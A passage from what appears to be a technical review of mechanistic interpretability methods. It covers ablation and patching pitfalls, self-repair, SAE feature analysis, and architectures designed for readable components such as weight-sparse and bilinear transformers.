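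Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, inserts the new activation only along chosen routes. They first looked for heads whose output affects the logits without passing through other heads. This is broader than a direct effect as defined earlier, because the route may include MLP layers. Three heads, which they called name movers, strongly raised the logit for "Mary" relative to "John". Two others had the opposite effect, including the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues later studied. Path patching into the name movers' queries then revealed four earlier heads that reduce the name movers' attention to "John".

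A clear result supports a different claim for each method:

| Method | Claim, for the texts tested |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The output depends on the component adding something rather than nothing |
| Mean ablation | The output depends on how the activation varies over the chosen texts |
| Resample ablation | The output depends on the activation coming from this text and not another |
| Activation patching | The activation from one text is enough to move the answer on another |
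| Path patching | The change has its effect through the chosen route |

### Later components that make up for a removed one

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy "Mary" to the output on this task began to do so. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these backup heads compensate. The difference between the two names' logits was 2.57 in the intact model, and removing all three name movers changed it by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

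A simple case shows why testing one head at a time can miss both kinds of head. Suppose that the main head adds 1 to the logit of "Mary", and that a backup adds 1 only when the main head is missing:

| Removed | Added to the logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Main head | 1 |
| Backup | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Gong and colleagues prove that, while the main heads are in place, a perfectly dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant head. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, with and without the main heads (the name movers), and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. Given a random backup and a random other head, it ranks the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar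 damage, their method's figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the growth depended on which heads were missing. The method only works if researchers already know which heads are the main ones.

Compensation also occurs outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when researchers removed an attention layer from the middle of a Chinchilla model, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lowered it less. This model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method of randomly disabling parts of a network during training that Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause.

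Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

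Some of this compensation comes only from the change in normalisation scale that direct logit attribution ignores. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the scale S′ after the ablation is smaller than the original scale S. If no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop. If S/S′ is 1.05, the logit rises by 0.225. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, and advise treating this figure as rough.

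More recent work questions whether the remaining compensation is a response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers moved these core neurons' activations in steps from their natural value towards their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much various later neurons and other directions helped the right answer. If λ is 1 at the natural value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value, a later direction's contribution was roughly

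contribution = c + γλ

Suppose c is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model the direction contributes −2, so it works against the right answer. With the core neurons halfway, it contributes 1. The direction follows the same line throughout, but someone who compared only these two points might think a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight.

Of the 81 directions they tested downstream of the core neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They had chosen directions whose token lists contained words about truth or falsity, so we can't use these counts to estimate how common counterweights are in general. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. The slopes tended to be steeper where the core neuron's writing vector aligned with the later direction's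 reading weights (rank correlation 0.73), so the weights could be used to partly predict which directions would compensate.

Ahmad and colleagues believe that counterweights explain self-repair in general, but their evidence comes mostly from one task, GPT-2's name task. Seven of the ten heads they could test there followed a line, all as counterweights, which leaves three unexplained. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier information from Pythia-410M, copy suppression faded almost to nothing and the net response of the backup heads grew. Cutting only the removed heads' direct input to the backups did not reproduce that growth, so the backups apparently respond to something that reaches them indirectly.

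Whichever explanation is right, a small ablation effect does not show that a component does nothing. Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation can still find the most important components, because the network usually compensates only partly for an ablation and a few components matter far more than the rest. Mistakes are more likely for components of borderline importance.

### Directions the model doesn't normally use

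Compensation can hide a component that matters, and patching can do the reverse by making an unused direction look important. Makelov and colleagues show how this happens when researchers patch one direction in a component and leave the rest of its activation alone. If v is the direction, with length one, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

patched activation = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v

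Suppose that a layer's activation has two coordinates. It is (1, 0) on the Eiffel Tower prompt and (−1, 0) on the Colosseum prompt. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, and a positive value there would favour "Paris", but it is zero on both prompts. If we patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, the Colosseum activation becomes

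(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Patching along v moves the model towards "Paris" because it converts a difference that has no effect on the output into a change along a direction where activations are normally zero. Patching the whole activation would have given (1, 0), which would not have changed the output. The shift towards "Paris" therefore doesn't show that v represents the landmark's location.

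MLP layers have plenty of room for this. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer but only 768 residual-stream dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the name task using distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the model's output as intended when patched. The search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, so they don't reject the method as a whole.

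Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. For example, suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0 on the Colosseum prompt, and the first raises "Paris" by 1 while the second lowers it by 1. Activity along (1, 1) has no effect on "Paris", and activity along (1, −1) is the same on both prompts. The first neuron's axis is an equal mixture of these two directions, like v in the previous example, so it counts as an illusion under the definition, even though "this neuron raises 'Paris' when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower" is a true description of it.

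We therefore can't use the algebra alone to tell an unused direction from two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but their results suggest that such a direction exists in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate, and they doubt that so many layers contain signals that cancel exactly. Wu and colleagues attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. On either view, a successful patch shows that a change along v can produce the answer. To show that the model normally produces it that way, we would at least need to check that patching the whole component also works.

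### Activations that no text produces

The patched activation (0, 1) resembles neither of the activations it came from. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablations in general can create internal states that no input could produce and that models were never trained to handle. They first assumed that models were deliberately repairing themselves, but then found that part of the apparent repair came from how ablation changed the size of the residual stream.

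The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use shows how far an ablation can stray. If a is a neuron's natural activation, m is the midpoint between its values on a matched pair of true and false statements, and v is now the replacement value, then

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, zero ablation pushes the activation four times as far below the midpoint as the real false statement would. On the false statement, it quadruples the signal it was supposed to remove. Replacing the activation with an average of 4 removes the signal completely for this pair. But if the activations are 7 on the true statement and 6 on the false one, the midpoint is 6.5, and the same replacement pushes the true statement's activation five times as far below the midpoint as the real false statement would.

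Rushing and Nanda suggest staying closer to normal conditions by avoiding zero ablation, holding normalisation fixed or using path patching. None of these guarantees a natural state. Path patching, for example, gives one later component a head's new output while others still receive the old one, which cannot happen in an ordinary run. This matters more for describing a component's role in ordinary text than for steering a model, because steering itself creates an unnatural state and the engineer needs to know what happens in it.

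### One feature, many effects

Even a carefully controlled ablation can have different effects in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation for SAE features after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they collected up to 64 contexts where it was active. In each context, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature and recorded how every token's logit changed. Using the reconstruction in both runs kept the SAE's errors out of the comparison.

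Each context gives one vector of logit changes, and together these vectors form a cloud. The change to the residual stream always lies along the feature's writing vector, so any variation in the direction of the logit changes comes from later computation. The method, called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), rescales each vector of changes to length one and calculates

consistency = average of v_i · v_k over all pairs of different contexts

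where v_i is the rescaled vector for context i. With four contexts, the score would be:

| Effect of removing the feature | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Lowers "France" every time | 1 |
| Lowers "France" twice and raises it twice | −0.33 |
| Lowers a different, unrelated token each time | 0 |

FEGA also checks whether the cloud lies along one line with both signs, splits into a few clusters or fits within a few dimensions.

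Hoang and colleagues expected the shape of the cloud to depend on whether a feature is value-like or pointer-like, terms they borrow from programming. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on content from the prompt, such as copying the word that followed the same phrase earlier. To find value-like features, they searched for those needed to change the country that the model gives for a city. For pointer-like features, they took those active on at least 90 per cent of prompts in tasks such as copying random words, applying made-up rules and translating from examples.

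The pointer-like features clearly mattered. In one task, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94 per cent on average. But very few features of either kind had one consistent direction of effect:

| Features | Number analysed | One direction | A few dimensions | Other or no clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
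| Pointer-like, three SAEs together | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,632 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 729 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,214 |

The effects of value-like features were confined to a few dimensions far more often, in 14 to 36 per cent of cases depending on the SAE, but were no more likely to follow a single direction. None of the categories fitted 159 of the 239 pointer-like features. The study covers one layer of one model, and the categories depend on thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose.

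FEGA's test for a single direction is also stricter than most one-line descriptions require. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers "France" by 1 and also causes other changes that have a combined length of 1.5 and are unrelated from one text to the next. The consistency score would be 1/(1 + 1.5²), or about 0.31, even though "raises 'France'" would be correct every time. Such a description can still be useful as a claim about one token or an average over stated texts, but it doesn't cover everything the feature does to the output.

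A list of promoted tokens is the wrong kind of description for a pointer-like feature. A feature that perfectly copied the right word would raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so FEGA would find no common direction. The description "raises the logit of whichever word followed this phrase before" would state the feature's role and predict a different effect for each prompt. We could test it by removing the feature and checking whether the logit of the right word falls each time. A feature whose effects form a scattered cloud has no fixed effect on the vocabulary, but it may still do the same job in every prompt.

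### Features that never activate

An SAE feature can also fail by never activating on the concept that its writing vector matches. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, calls such features causally inert. Most of the evidence comes from a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on this network, matched each of the 22 to the SAE feature with the most similar writing vector, and presented each artificial feature by itself 500 times. Two of the 22 matched SAE features never activated in a good SAE, compared with 17 in a deliberately poor one.

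Bal's summary describes those 17 features, or 77 per cent, as having passed a standard recovery test, a cosine of at least 0.9, but the detailed results show only one of them passing. When Bal retrained the SAEs with a more reproducible procedure, three of the 18 features that passed were inert in the poor SAE and two of 22 were inert in the good one, as before. These lower figures better indicate how often a well-matched feature fails to activate, though they come from one training run per SAE.

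The matching rule explains the two failures in the good SAE. The toy network had stored some artificial features in opposite directions, and the SAE used one feature for each pair. That feature activated for only one member of the pair. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so a value of −0.9997 counted as an almost perfect match. Bal could still raise the other member's output by forcing the SAE feature to a negative activation, but the SAE never produces negative activations, so no input creates this state either.

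Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched features was inert. With so few cases, the true share of matched features that are inert could be anywhere from under 1 to 58 per cent. Researchers can easily detect an inert feature before intervening by running the SAE on texts that contain the concept and checking whether the feature activates.

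## Networks trained to have readable components

Neurons in an ordinary trained network can be hard to describe because they may respond to several unrelated things and write to directions that many later components read. Some researchers change the architecture or the training to make components easier to describe, which might reduce the testing each description needs.

Gao and colleagues, in their survey of such "intrinsic" designs, require the readable parts to lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them directly changes the output. They sort the designs by five principles:

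| Principle | What designers do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Use operations with a clear mathematical meaning | Less expressive models, slower training |
| Concept alignment | Tie internal variables to named concepts | Extra labels or lost information |
| Representational decomposability | Keep independent factors in separate subspaces | Hard to enforce without supervision |
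| Explicit modularisation | Route each input through specialised modules | Complicated routing |
| Latent sparsity induction | Train the model to use few weights or activations | Harder training |

The survey also warns that sparsity doesn't guarantee clear meaning, since a neuron that is rarely active can still respond to unrelated things.

### Fewer active neurons

An early attempt changed little more than the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in a transformer's MLP layers with

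SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax gives the largest input most of the weight, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. Suppose that one feature lies along a single neuron and another, equally long, is spread over four:

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (3.8, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(2, 2, 2, 2) = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

"Softmax Linear Units" replaces the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with one that multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax across the layer. This function keeps about 95 per cent of the length of a vector concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), but only 25 per cent of the length of one spread evenly over four, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), so training favours giving a feature its own neuron. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which people quickly found a clear hypothesis rose from 35 to 60 per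 cent, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

With this change alone, the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. An extra normalisation step after SoLU restored their performance, but it also rescales the layer's output to a standard size, which enlarges a vector again if SoLU has shrunk all its values. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition partly returned through these small activations. They interpreted the activations from before the extra step, so someone could dismiss a value as negligible even though later layers receive it enlarged. The blinded tests also covered only what activates a neuron, not its downstream effects.

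In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) set all but the K largest activations in each MLP layer to zero, so that no small activations are left over. Their main model, which has five layers and writes children's stories, keeps 8 of 8,192 neurons active per layer. A language model given descriptions of the model's neurons could tell texts that activated them from texts that didn't 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model with the same loss. To explain individual predictions, they ranked neurons by ablation and kept adding them until the selected neurons alone nearly reproduced the model's probability for the predicted token. This typically took about 12 neurons.

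Because this model's units were known in advance, it could also be used to test methods for finding them. In one layer, the average cosine similarity between each neuron's writing vector and its closest match was only 0.47 for a trained SAE and 0.71 for a transcoder. An SAE can therefore recover a layer's units poorly even when the layer adds up a few vectors at a time.

### Weight-sparse transformers

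In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a separate team at OpenAI (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) limited the connections between components instead of their activity. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the share of entries they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

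Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, called channels. Rotating the residual stream makes no difference in an ordinary transformer, but here it would make most of the zero weights non-zero, so an individual channel is more likely to be meaningful. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds that this kind of training rules out interference weights, the unintended connections that make virtual weights hard to interpret.

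To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or deletes individual neurons and channels, minimising

task loss + c × (number of parts kept)

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A deleted part stays at its average activation over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86 per cent. At any given task loss, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same general loss.

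One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has only nine connections, and its main parts are:

| Part | When it is active | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| "Quote detector" neuron | Positive on either kind of opening mark | Makes the attention head attend to the mark |
| "Quote type" neuron | Positive on double marks, negative on single ones | Supplies the type of mark |
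| Attention head in layer 10 | Attends from the last token to the opening mark | Copies the type and so promotes the matching mark |

In a double-quoted string, both neurons are positive on the same token, so we couldn't learn from those activations that the neurons have different roles. We can see this from their outgoing weights, because the first neuron feeds the head's key and the second feeds its value.

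Ablation gave evidence that the model used these circuits to do the task. The model could still do the task when the researchers fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they fixed only the circuit's parts. They also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and used activation patching to test their descriptions of the parts.

These descriptions apply to the task, but only some parts of the quotation circuit had the same meaning throughout the training text. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that the two neurons and the head's key and value channels have to the rest of the network. The other 32 may serve purposes that the description leaves out.

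A second circuit provides stronger evidence because it predicted mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Suppose that the signal is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the threshold is 0.15:

| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Model's answer |
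|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

The complete model failed on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These tests needed only new prompts, so they avoided the unnatural internal states that ablation can create.

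The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable capability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

### Circuits that pruning can create

Pruning deletes most of the network, and the remaining parts may then work differently. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The method found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" to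 match the name took about ten parts.

Some components also changed roles. One activated negatively on female names in the pruned model but positively on male names in the original. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels barely activated on any word except the name.

Pruned circuits could also generalise differently from the original model. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent.

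Drori blames the pruning method, not necessarily sparse training. The experiments set deleted parts to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues say that even with averages, their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps activations the description treats as equivalent. This objection applies less to the bracket circuit, because its predictions held in the unpruned model.

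Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid task-specific pruning by removing one weight at a time. They show a language model where the removal most changes the transformer's predictions, and it writes short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. If removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units, restoring it where a good rule applies might reduce that increase to 1, while restoring it everywhere else might only reduce it to 9.

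Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that 15 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a rule for when the weight matters that held reliably on fresh text. The figure was 9.6 per cent for a sparse model trained on stories and 1.5 per cent for its ordinary counterpart. The shares depend on which language model writes the rules, but they were always higher for the sparse models. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate weights mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Finding the rules required an ablation for every weight.

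### Bilinear MLPs

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, make the weights easier to analyse by removing the Swish function from gated neurons. A neuron's activation is then just the product of two dot products:

a = (w · x) × (v · x)

Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries in x, with the same weights for every input. With Swish, the effect of a pair would also depend on everything else that reaches the gate.

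To find out what makes the whole layer write along a direction u, we add up these products over all its neurons, weighting each neuron by how strongly it writes along u. This gives a symmetric matrix Q, and

output along u = xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

where the e_i are Q's eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular input directions, and the λ_i are its eigenvalues. The formula is exact, and if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few input directions explain most of the output.

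Suppose that x₁ measures whether the current word is a negation such as "not", x₂ measures whether the model expects a word such as "bad", and one neuron multiplies them to promote "good". Its output is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only one of the two is present, the terms are 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. If both are present, the terms are 1 and 0, and the neuron promotes "good".

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit like this in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stood out. The corresponding terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the activation of the SAE feature that the circuit computes, rising to 0.76 for large activations. They chose this circuit as an example, but for most SAE features in three models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 where the feature was active. Using only the weights of a small handwritten-digit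 classifier, they also constructed patterns that, when added to images, made the classifier mistake the images for a chosen digit.

The method requires choosing u, and in deeper models Pearce and colleagues took it from SAEs trained on activations, so the method still depends on data. The formula covers only one layer, so it doesn't show what later layers do with the output. Bilinear layers performed as well as Swish-gated ones for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a new activation function to close that gap while keeping the weights analysable.

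### How much testing remains

Supporters of these designs can argue that they make it easier to infer what a component does from what we observe. A neuron's activations are a poor guide to its role when it responds to many things and many components use its output. If a neuron responds to one thing and has ten connections, we can inspect all of them.

This is a good argument for reading weights, but activations alone still don't show whether a neuron raises or lowers a logit. The number of possible effects also grows quickly with depth. If every component feeds ten others, a neuron can influence up to 1,000 components three steps later. The quotation circuit was easy to follow partly because pruning had already removed everything irrelevant to the task. The OpenAI team doubted that anyone could trace the bracket circuit, whose six channels have 283 connections, without data from the task.

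Researchers still used interventions to find or check most of these descriptions. So far, sparse designs have reduced the number of parts researchers have to examine. In the bracket case, the sparse design also led to a hypothesis precise enough to test with prompts alone.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models doing simple tasks. Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that weight-sparse models are still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. For a fixed number of non-zero weights, wider models were more capable and had simpler circuits. However, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

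Researchers have also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They took a trained ordinary model and trained a sparse model to match it, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers.

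Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reached a much larger scale by making a smaller part of the model readable. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns by filling in masked tokens. A module just before the unembedding is trained on a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from a remainder they don't cover. Engineers can raise or lower a concept to steer the output.

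Across a thousandfold range of training compute, the module reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with compute. With more compute, the model predicted concepts more accurately and relied on them more. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. So Madsen and colleagues have good evidence that a readable final stage can scale. The layers before it still form a transformer whose neurons have no assigned meanings, and finding out what one of those neurons does takes the same work as in any other model.
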